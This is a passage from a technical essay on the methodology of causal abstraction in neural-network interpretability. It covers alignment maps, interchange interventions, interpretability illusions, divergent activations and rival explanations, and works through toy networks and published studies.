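Counting only the simplest actions as interventions is closest to common sense. Suppose a sedentary person wants to know how a week of smoking would affect their heart. A study whose participants also took up vigorous exercise wouldn't answer the question, because smoking without the exercise is a simpler change. The participants can't keep everything else the same, though, since they will at least carry a lighter and take breaks.

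However, people can disagree about what is simple. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, a player goes to one of six positions, and positions 1, 2 and 3 are on the left. The odd positions give a reward of 1 and the even ones a penalty of 1. A model in which the side determines the chance of a reward predicts that going left earns a reward two times in three. This is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick one of the three positions at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the player always ends up at position 2 and gets the penalty, which refutes the model. The measure of simplicity also has to come from outside the model. If we called an action simple because it changed few of the model's variables, the choice of model would again determine which experiments counted against it.

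### Whether causal abstraction already supplies an interpretation

Definitions of causal abstraction include a map, ω, from low-level interventions to high-level ones, which looks like an interpretation. In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues object that ω only moves the question of what counts as an intervention down a level. An action counts as a high-level intervention if it counts as a matching low-level one, but deciding that would presumably require a still lower-level model. They conclude that causal abstraction rests on an infinite regress unless someone supplies an interpretation.

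They make an exception for neural networks. A network is built to be a causal model, and its wiring determines the causal graph, so it seems clear what counts as an intervention on an activation. Even the circular interpretation is harmless at this level, because we already have good reason to regard a particular model as the right one.

They also argue that an abstraction of a valid model can be invalid. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 is chosen at random, and a high-level model describes it with two independent binary digits. Setting the number sets both digits, and the high-level model is a τ-abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense. But under the interpretation that gives up D2, setting the number to 1 also counts as setting the second digit to 0. The high-level model predicts that the first digit will still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, but it is always 0.

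Conversely, a change of variables can make an invalid model valid without being a τ-abstraction. In one example, X₃ is the sum of X₁ and X₂ plus noise, and people can set X₁ and X₂ separately or together. Under the same interpretation, setting both also counts as setting X₁ alone, so it refutes the detailed model. A model that replaces X₁ and X₂ with their sum is valid, but it isn't a τ-abstraction, because setting X₁ alone changes the sum without corresponding to any intervention on it.

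A defender of causal abstraction can reply to the digits example that ω pairs "set the number to 1" with setting both digits, so nobody should have counted it as setting only one digit. This is a good reply if researchers chose ω without looking at the results, but if they chose it because it made the predictions come true, they have done what Sofia did.

The exception for neural networks therefore solves only half the problem, because overwriting an activation sets that activation, but whether it also sets B₁ depends on the alignment map. The map usually allows several activation patterns to stand for one value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* calls the set of such patterns a fiber. In the hand-built equality network, for example, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) set B₁ to 0. If the network had responded correctly to only one of them, a researcher couldn't fairly decide afterwards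 that the other was never an intervention on B₁.

### Whether a learned alignment confirms itself

Distributed alignment search chooses edits by their results. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how it trains the alignment until the edited network's output matches the high-level prediction. In effect, D1 becomes the goal of the search, which looks for edits that have the predicted results so that researchers can count them as the interventions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that only the output has to match.

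Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible search can easily confirm a hypothesis on the data it was given. They tested the algorithm for the equality task that only copies the first object, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. A map trained on 1,000 interventions reached more than 99 percent accuracy on those same interventions, but one trained on 1.28 million did little better than guessing. The higher score is therefore evidence about how much the map could memorize, not about the network.

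#### Testing on new interventions

Unlike Sofia, who judged each result separately, an alignment search ends with a single map that determines what counts as an intervention on any input. If researchers freeze the map and try new interventions, their prediction can fail.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* followed this procedure to search for a carried digit. It used 1,024 pairs of addition problems for training and another 256 to choose among four layers, two positions in the text and three runs of the search. The researchers then tested the frozen map on 64 new pairs, and it usually failed. The scores on the 256 tuning pairs were already only 3.1 and 9.4 percent in the two versions of the language model, so the final test confirmed a failure that was visible earlier. But unlike Sofia, the researchers had set up a test that their hypothesis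 could fail.

Testing a map on new interventions can refute the claim, but passing the test doesn't show that the map is a reasonable interpretation. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps passed such a test even on untrained language models, as long as the new sentences reused familiar names. A held-out test can expose a map only if the map relies on something the test changes.

Jørgensen and colleagues make a related point about learning causal models from experiments. Even if researchers correctly infer a model from actions that each change one variable, an untested action that changes two may refute it under the interpretations that give up D1 or D2. To guarantee that the model is valid, they have to assume something about all possible actions. Similarly, an alignment map that works for every sampled swap may fail if someone later edits the network in another way.

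#### Restricting the edits beforehand

Researchers who decide in advance to allow only rotations give up D1, because they exclude some edits that would produce exactly the predicted answers. This is a legitimate way to avoid the circularity, but a correct algorithm can then fail the test because the network stores its variables in a form that no rotation can isolate.

The size of the edit matters too, since swapping a large enough part of a layer transfers everything the answer depends on. Sutter and colleagues fixed the size before each search, at half the layer for language models. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, the standard method requires researchers to search for a suitable number of dimensions by hand, and the search for the carried digit learned the size along with the rotation. Choosing the size gives researchers another opportunity to pick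 the edits that confirm the hypothesis, so they should either fix it in advance or test it with the new interventions.

#### Giving a rival the same search

Sutter and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer, using the task with three pairs of objects, where the second pair and at least one other must match. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, and returns "yes" if either is true. The other checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does, and returns "yes" if both are true.

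They trained one network to use each algorithm, with each intermediate variable stored in a separate set of 12 of the second layer's 24 units. They then froze the networks and searched each for both algorithms. When the maps were rotations, the algorithm that a network had learned scored about 100 percent in the second layer, while the other algorithm scored about 75 percent in one network and 65 percent in the other. When the maps were reversible neural networks, the other algorithm did almost as well as the learned one.

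Half of the interventions in this test should have changed the answer, so a part of the network with no effect on the answer would have scored 50 percent. A researcher who tested only the wrong algorithm might have taken its 75 percent score as partial confirmation. Comparing it with a rival algorithm corrects this mistake, but only if the permitted maps are too limited to fit both. The test was also easy for rotations, because training had already put the variables in separate groups of units.

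### Whether a field's conventions can supply the interpretation

According to Jørgensen and colleagues, successful sciences often rely on unwritten restrictions. Experimental protocols, background knowledge and conventions determine which actions count as a given intervention, and a result refutes a model only relative to those restrictions. For example, no two cataract operations are exactly the same physical process, since the time, place and equipment vary, but we count them all as the same operation, and we can do so before we know how the patients fared.

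This suits an inferentialist. Deciding which edits count as setting B₁ is part of characterizing the model, and Khalifa and colleagues already leave that to the scientific community. The framework also doesn't require realism about high-level variables. Interventional validity depends only on whether predictions match results under an interpretation, and Jørgensen and colleagues stress that a system can have more than one valid causal representation.

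But agreement alone is not enough. If every interpretability researcher accepted that the right edits are whichever ones give the hypothesis its highest score, the field would have a clear convention, but it would be the same as Sofia's. A convention avoids the circularity only if it classifies an edit before anyone sees the result, and does so the same way for every hypothesis under test. The convention about cataract operations meets this standard. So does a rule that allows only rotations of a fixed size, as long as researchers don't relax it when a favored hypothesis fails.

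Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that researchers in causal abstraction share even an implicit consensus about what counts as carrying out an intervention. In one of their examples, someone tries to make a language model more honest by training it on human ratings of its answers, or by "constitutional AI", in which written principles guide the training. They think researchers have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention on honesty. They expect even less agreement when a language model proposes the experiments and a human scientist carries them out.

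Work on activations has produced similar cases. Lin and Liu recount that Makelov and colleagues got the same change in a network's behavior whether they patched the apparent direction for a feature or activated a perpendicular direction in the same subspace. Neither the behavior nor a convention of "patching the feature" determines which of these edits sets the feature.

Lin and Liu's disclosure norm suggests a modest remedy, which is for researchers to state beforehand which edits are eligible and why, and what result would make them give up the algorithm instead of the map. If they allowed only rotations and then failed to find a carried digit, they would have to conclude that they had no support for a carry variable in the layers they searched. Without such a commitment, they could try more flexible maps until one succeeded, and might end up with a variable that the model doesn't appear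 to use, like the carry in Llama.

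## Interventions that put a network in states it never reaches on its own

Even if researchers fix the alignment map and the permitted edits in advance, and every edit has the predicted effect, the edits may work by a route that the network doesn't use when left alone. An edit replaces some activations and keeps others, which may create a combination that no input produces. Training fitted the later layers to the combinations that inputs do produce. On other combinations, units that are normally silent can become active and happen to push the answer in the predicted direction. The researchers then know what the edit does, but not how the network ordinarily gets its answers.

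### Copying half of a pair

In the small equality network, the units H₁ and H₂ together represent B₁. They are (0, 0) when the first pair matches, and otherwise they equal the pair, either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Take a base input whose first pair is (0, 1) and a source input whose first pair is (1, 0). If we copy only H₁ from the source, the two units become (1, 1), which no input produces.

A map that checks whether the two units are equal assigns this state to "same". But the rest of the network depends only on their sum, p, which is now 2, and on the corresponding sum for the second pair, q. The outputs are as follows:

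| Second pair | p and q | Sum before the last ReLU | Y | Network's answer | Circuit's prediction if B₁ is "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 2 and 0 | 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| different | 2 and 1 | 1 − 2.97 = −1.97 | 0 | yes | no |

Both predictions are wrong, because the network still answers as it does when the first pair is different.

Another map could assign "same" only when p is 0. The two maps agree on every input, but the second also predicts both answers in the table. The unusual state therefore shows which map fits the later layers better, which ordinary inputs can't show. The second map also fails if we set H₁ and H₂ to 100 while the second pair is different. The sum is then 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and the network answers "no", although the answer should be "yes" when both pairs are different.

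The same edit can also produce a misleading success. Suppose a researcher believes that H₁ alone holds B₁. The first pair is mismatched in both the base and the source, so copying H₁ should leave the answer unchanged, and it does. This result counts toward interchange-intervention accuracy even though p is 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. Swapping the base and the source reveals the mistake. Copying H₁ = 0 into (1, 0) gives (0, 0), the state for a matching pair, and the answer changes when it shouldn't.

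### The debate over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how such successes can arise when researchers patch a direction instead of whole units. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃. An input x sets them to (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network copies its input to its output through h₃. The unit h₁, which they call disconnected, varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, which means it is always 0 on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

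Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ replaces the sum h₁ + h₂ with its value on the source and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ unchanged. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the sum goes from 1 to 5 and the difference stays at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had copied the source's value into h₃, but h₃ is still 1. The patch activates h₂, which is normally dormant, through variation in h₁, which is disconnected from the output. Parasite features, such as the apparent carry variable in Llama, also join unrelated directions in this way.

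Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of supplying the name that appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction for the order of the names in each of two places. One was an MLP block (a group of ordinary units between attention layers) that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed, followed by the share of answers it flipped. If a patch removed more than 100 percent of the preference, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

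| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations there | −8%, 0.0% | 123.6%, 54.8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7%, 4.2% | 140.7%, 74.8% |
| Only the part of the direction that later steps can use | 13.5%, 0.2% | 127.5%, 63.1% |

In the MLP block, patching the learned direction removed almost half the preference, but patching the whole block, which includes that direction, removed none. The direction therefore worked only because the block's other activations were left unpatched. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so the result was not simply overfitting to the training examples. After the block's weights were replaced with random ones, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect.

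In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They thought these cases reflected how networks distribute information, and argued that the test for illusions would also classify good explanations as illusions. In the three-unit network, the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of any direction that affects the output lies along (0, 2, 1). When Wu and colleagues patched only that part of the h₃ direction, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ itself looked like an illusion by this test.

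Wu and colleagues' calculation depends on not rescaling the usable part of h₃ to length one. Makelov and colleagues did rescale it, and the patch then gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make h₃ look even worse, but this is a mistake. However, the illusory direction has the same usable part, so it also passes the test. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network with only one output. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not for the reason they gave.

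Patching whole components distinguishes them. If we copy h₁ and h₂ from the source, the hidden units become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. But this treats h₁ and h₂ as a component separate from h₃. Makelov and colleagues concede that this division is artificial in their example, since rotating the three units would give the illusory direction the role of h₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP block with the residual stream. How far one agrees that the direction is illusory therefore depends on whether one thinks an explanation should respect the network's own components.

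Wu and colleagues also regarded a patch that flips only 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, and pointed out that the other measure can be large when behavior hardly changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing half the preference is a large effect for one component, because several components contribute to the answer and three such effects together would flip it. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher who relied on interchange-intervention accuracy would not have counted this direction as a finding. Wu and colleagues' own experiments reached an accuracy of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP block, so the two groups agree on where the model holds the information.

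In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained a separate direction on each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that this tests only the trivial hypothesis "return the source's answer", with no new facts to check whether the direction generalizes. The objection is sound for the experiment on facts, but it doesn't apply to the one on names.

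### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Wu and colleagues wrote that interchange interventions stay among the activations that inputs produce "by construction". This is true of each copied part by itself, but usually not of the resulting combination of activations. Even copying h₃ in the three-unit network gives the state (1, 0, 5), which no input produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. Suppose a network's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the center, outside the disc. Points made by swapping coordinates are certain to stay within the region of ordinary activations only if that region is a box whose sides line up with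 the axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping values under a learned alignment map. With all three, the edited activations differed from ordinary ones more than ordinary activations differed from each other.

Such divergence is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later layers. For example, the next layer's weights may cancel it out, or later layers may use only a value's sign, so changing 3 to 5 makes no difference. Divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind but affects the answer after the edit.

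Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, a to d, that feed into three units:

- ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- ReLU(b − 0.5)
- ReLU(a + b − c − d).

The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two kinds of input. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activations | Three units | Score |
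|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds with both kinds of B. With the first kind, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive on every ordinary input. With the second kind, the three units take the same values as they do for the first kind of A, so the rest of the calculation is ordinary. Yet at the point of the edit, both edited states are the same distance, about 0.87, from the nearest ordinary activations, so this distance doesn't distinguish the misleading success from the other.

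A hidden pathway can also have effects that the researcher's tests miss. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, which becomes more likely as a number supplied by the context increases. After the edit to the first kind of B, the network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the edit, it answers C only when the number exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would think that the edit only turned B into A.

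As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for an alignment map. For each edit, they average the ordinary activations that have the intended high-level values, and penalize the edited activations for being far from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, a search that used only a version of the penalty produced a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual search, and accuracy was above 99 percent for both. Maps with less divergence also tended to work better on classes that weren't used in the search. But the penalty also discourages harmless divergence, and hidden pathways may remain.

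### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Nobody knows which successful edits in a real language model are misleading, so it is hard to check a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. A planted unit activates only if activity in a chosen direction exceeds its highest value on any of the test prompts, so the pathways do nothing on those prompts unless an edit activates them. If an edit succeeds but the answer reverts when they switch the pathways off, they know the edit worked through the wrong mechanism.

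Their tasks were to make verbs agree with their subjects and to choose between "he" and "she". Their detector checks what happens after the edit:

1. Record the range of values that each later MLP unit takes in ordinary runs with the same answer.
2. Rerun the edited network, forcing each of those units to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

A second version also moves each later layer's activations toward similar activations from ordinary runs. The table compares both versions with a simpler detector, which measures the distance from the edited activations to the nearest ordinary ones. Each figure is the chance that the detector scores a wrong-route success higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover all the models and both tasks.

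| Detector | Some units leave their usual range | Every unit stays in its usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the edit | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Forcing units into range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also moving toward ordinary activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was often worse than guessing at detecting planted pathways. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, typical-looking edit, whereas genuine successes often need a larger one. Their detector did well when individual units left their usual range, but they treat this as a sanity check because the detector is designed to catch that. In a harder test, they spread a pathway over 128 existing units and kept each in its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual. The second version of the detector often caught these pathways, but it failed on the pronoun task in the largest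 model.

Liu and Chen also ran distributed alignment search on the models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, between 81 and 100 percent of the search's successes relied mainly on those pathways when some units left their usual range. On verb agreement, the share was at most about 7 percent in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was strong, but between 47 and 76 percent in the largest model. A search that rewards only the right answer uses whichever pathway is easiest, so its high accuracy may be no evidence of the model's own mechanism.

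In GPT-2, a penalty on unusual later activity cut the share of successes that used the wrong route on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal, at least 92 percent of the remaining successes used the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

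Planted pathways don't show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard edits relied heavily on units outside their usual range, except in a restricted search in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement did. Those 49 are good candidates for wrong-route successes, but nobody can confirm them without knowing the model's real mechanism. Checking for out-of-range units caught between 80 and 94 percent of wrong-route successes through the planted pathways that took units out of range, but at most 2.6 percent of those through the other planted pathways. Hidden pathways that take units out of range therefore seem rare in standard edits on these tasks, but other hidden pathways could be common because the check would miss most of them.

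### What unusual states are evidence of

One response is to accept evidence only from states that the network can reach by itself. The definition of constructive abstraction gives this some support, since Geiger and colleagues leave the map undefined for values the network can't reach by itself. Under this rule, the circuit's failure when H₁ and H₂ are (1, 1) doesn't count against it. This is reasonable if the claim is only that the network compares the two pairs on ordinary inputs.

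However, the rule would exclude nearly all useful experiments if it applied to the whole state of the network, because an intervention is supposed to separate a variable from its usual causes, and often from other variables that normally change with it. Copying h₃ also puts the three-unit network in an unreachable state, yet everyone accepts that edit. A better rule for claims about ordinary computation is that the later parts of the network should work after the edit as they do in some ordinary run. Of the edits to the two kinds of B, only the second meets this standard.

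The opposite response is that knowing how to control a network in unusual states is also causal knowledge. On the interventionist view of explanation, it is a causal fact what would happen under a possible change, however rarely that change occurs. Suppose part A of a network feeds part B, and their values, a and b, are equal on every ordinary input. One network outputs a + b and another outputs a + b + a(b − a), so they give the same output on every ordinary input. If a starts at 0, they also agree when we change only A and let B respond, or change only B. But if we set a to 1 and hold b at 0, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

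*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers hypotheses in which the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in the values of the patched parts, and each part affects the next linearly. Patching one part at a time can't detect differences along 30 percent of the dimensions of this class when there are two parts, or 71.4 percent when there are five. Patching several parts together can detect them, because it reaches combinations of values that the network wouldn't produce after a single change.

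Kadu and colleagues used such combinations of patches to test two connected attention heads in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. They held the second head's output at its original value, then at a replacement value, and checked whether the effect of this replacement depended on the first head. In the median run, changing the first head altered the effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size. They describe the result as exploratory, but it is useful evidence, which single patches could not have provided, that the second head's effect stays about the same when the first head changes.

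The disagreement largely disappears once we specify what the user wants to infer. Pushing a parked car makes it roll, but that doesn't show that cars usually move because people push them. Similarly, the direction in GPT-2's MLP block does affect the model's preference between the names, but it is poor evidence about how the model ordinarily chooses one. Someone who only wants to steer the model can use such a direction if it works well enough. Liu and Chen accept that a claim about control may hold even when the intervention produces unusual activity. The edit still needs testing in the contexts where it will be applied, since a hidden pathway may change the answer in some of them.

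The evidence needed depends on the inference. Successfully swapping a variable's values is poor evidence that deleting it will remove an ability, as the supposed carry variable in Llama showed.

The choice between the two maps of the equality network also depends on the intended use. The map that checks whether H₁ and H₂ are equal works as well as the map that checks whether their sum is zero, provided the user only gives the network inputs or copies H₁ and H₂ together. If the user overwrites H₁ alone, only the sum map gives the right predictions, and even that map fails if the new value is large enough.

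## Rival models and predictions beyond the tested inputs

The two maps of the equality network give the same predictions for every input, so a researcher who only varied the inputs couldn't choose between them. The same problem can arise with whole algorithms, when two high-level models both predict the result of every test that researchers have run on a network but disagree about a test that nobody has run. The results then support both models equally, so a researcher can claim at most that the network works like one of the models that fit, and can't call either of them "the network's algorithm".

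### When tests leave more than one model standing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the situation with three ingredients: a set of candidate explanations, a probability distribution μ over questions about the network, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. A typical question is what the output would be if a certain unit were 0. The risk of an explanation e is its average error,

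L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest risk, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 minus a risk of this kind, so high accuracy for one explanation doesn't show that its rivals have lower accuracy.

Running more tests of the same kind makes the risk estimate more precise but doesn't distinguish between candidate models that perform equally well on those tests. To do that, researchers have to run different kinds of tests or allow fewer candidates. Dropping tests can't help, because a candidate that passes all of them also passes any subset.

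An invented network shows that whether a hypothesis passes can depend on which interventions are used to test it. The network copies one input bit to two units, p and q, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. One researcher proposes that the bit reaches the output through p, and another that it does so through q. Each sets the other's unit to 0 and finds that the network still answers correctly, so both hypotheses pass. A preference for simplicity can't decide between them, because they differ only in which unit they name. Interchange interventions refute both. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 0, copying p's value from the source run into the base run leaves q at 1, so the output stays at 1, where the first researcher predicted 0.

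### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rivals in networks small enough to search almost completely. They called two explanations incompatible if both had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way, but named different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Their first network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. They searched it in two directions:

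- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate that were consistent with the units feeding into it.
- **Algorithm first.** They took a formula for XOR, tried to match its intermediate steps with groups of units, and kept the matches for which interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 percent.

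In the first search, 85 subnetworks passed, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each. In the second, 159 matches passed, although the researchers tried only two formulas. Altogether, the searches found more than 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden units.

The same searches on many other networks found exactly one algorithm-first explanation in fewer than 2 percent of them, and exactly one circuit-first explanation in none. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

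Many of these explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network, four of 56 possible formulas passed, but they represent only two distinct algorithms. One is "A or B, and not both". The other computes the complete answer and then redundantly combines it with "A or B". Each algorithm appears as two formulas that differ only in swapping the labels 0 and 1 for the intermediate variables, as De Morgan's laws show.

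Some of the matches do conflict, however. This network's first hidden layer has three units, U, V and W. Two matches passed for the formula "A or B, and not both". Both assign "not both" to V, but one assigns "A or B" to U and the other assigns it to W. Suppose we run the network on the base (1, 0) and copy in only W's value from the source (0, 0). The match that uses W predicts an output of 0, and the network must output 0 because this match had perfect accuracy. But the match that uses U predicts that the output stays 1, because it assigns no part of the formula to W.

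Each match therefore shows that the other explanation wrongly leaves out the remaining unit. Interchange-intervention accuracy did not reveal this because it is measured by changing only the parts that an explanation includes. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which researchers would have to justify causally whatever they leave out of an explanation. Their totals are better evidence that the usual criteria are weak than that a small network runs thousands of algorithms.

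Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. Someone who wants a single explanation could choose the sparsest one, but they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different candidate. They also point out that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

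The comparison with mechanics supports the pragmatic view only when rival explanations give the same answer for everything the user wants to predict. The two versions of mechanics give the same predictions, so a physicist can use either. The match that uses U and the match that uses W give different predictions for what happens when someone overwrites W, so a user who plans to overwrite W has to know which match is right.

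### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can compare the circuits they find in it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, and the researchers varied only how common its tokens were.

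The circuits for rare and common items contained different connections. But the connections found only at one frequency also helped with the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequencies were enough to achieve at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches at a single frequency produced different circuits. As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure detected that the rules used different mechanisms. The main result is therefore good evidence that different circuits can carry out the same computation.

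Other studies found rivals that are harder to reconcile. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. To show whether two circuits are rivals, researchers have to compare their parts and also run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other.

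### When two interpretations are equivalent

To count rival interpretations, we need to know when two of them are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that they describe the same networks. The two distinct XOR algorithms both fit one network, but that does not make them equivalent, because they may not both fit others. Formulas that differ only in their labels have the same implementations, provided that an alignment map is allowed to swap 0 and 1.

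The paper also gives a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without finding out what it is:

1. Make a variant of the first network by altering parts that play no role in the task, so that its algorithm stays the same.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are at least as close to the variant's as to the second network's. Activations are close if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other with little error.
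3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat the whole procedure n times. Let s be the number of checks in which the variant was at least as close.

The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the networks share an algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time, so s is near n and congruity is near 1. If they don't, the variant is nearly always closer, so s is near 2n and congruity is near 0.

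The researchers tried this on 600 networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, language models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits.

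If a small model and a large one are equivalent, researchers may be able to interpret the small one and apply the result to both. But congruity can't show which of two rival algorithms a single network runs. Its first step also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and for the language models the researchers took that information from published circuits. The underlying definition depends on which alignment maps are permitted. If every map is allowed, having the same implementations means little.

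### Two inputs that are always equal

Rival models can also remain viable because no tested input distinguishes between them. Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂. Unit x₃ copies x₁, unit x₄ copies x₂, and the output x₅ copies x₃. Nothing depends on x₄, so the output depends only on x₁. In the data, however, x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

The proposed high-level model is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. We correctly match Y₂ with x₃ and Y₃ with x₅, but we match Y₁ with x₂, which is the wrong input. The description still passes every test on the data.

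| Input | Intervention | Network: x₂, x₃, x₅ | High-level model: Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | set Y₂ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | set Y₂ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last row is outside the data, and there the high-level model predicts 0 while the network outputs 1.

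One reply is that a claim should state which inputs it covers, here those where x₁ equals x₂. Narrow explanations can be useful, since a network may use a method that works on typical inputs and fails on contrived ones. Some restriction is also unavoidable, because no finite set of tests can show that a description holds on untested inputs without further assumptions. For any finite list of inputs, one could build a network that fits the description on the list and adds 1 to its output on every other input.

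The reply is that the description was already wrong within its range. On (1, 1), the output is 1 because x₁ is 1, and x₂ does not affect it. The failure on (1, 0) reveals that existing mistake. Hooke's law is different because it does describe a spring correctly within its range.

On an interventionist view, the rejoinder is right. The claim that x₂ drives the output on (1, 1) means that changing x₂ alone would change the output, and it wouldn't. If we state the range of inputs, the predictions hold, but this causal claim is still false. The formal definition is only partly responsible for the error. When the inputs are equal, a map that reads x₂ gives the same values as one that reads x₁, so the definition can't distinguish between them. We credited x₂ only through our label for Y₁. A researcher who has seen only equal inputs can still claim that their shared value reaches the output through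 x₃.

Something similar could easily happen with a language model. If the subject is the first noun in every test sentence, "the verb agrees with the first noun" and "the verb agrees with the subject" will pass the same tests. But if a sentence begins "Near the doors, the key", the first rule predicts a plural verb and the second predicts a singular one.

### Prediction as a condition on good explanations

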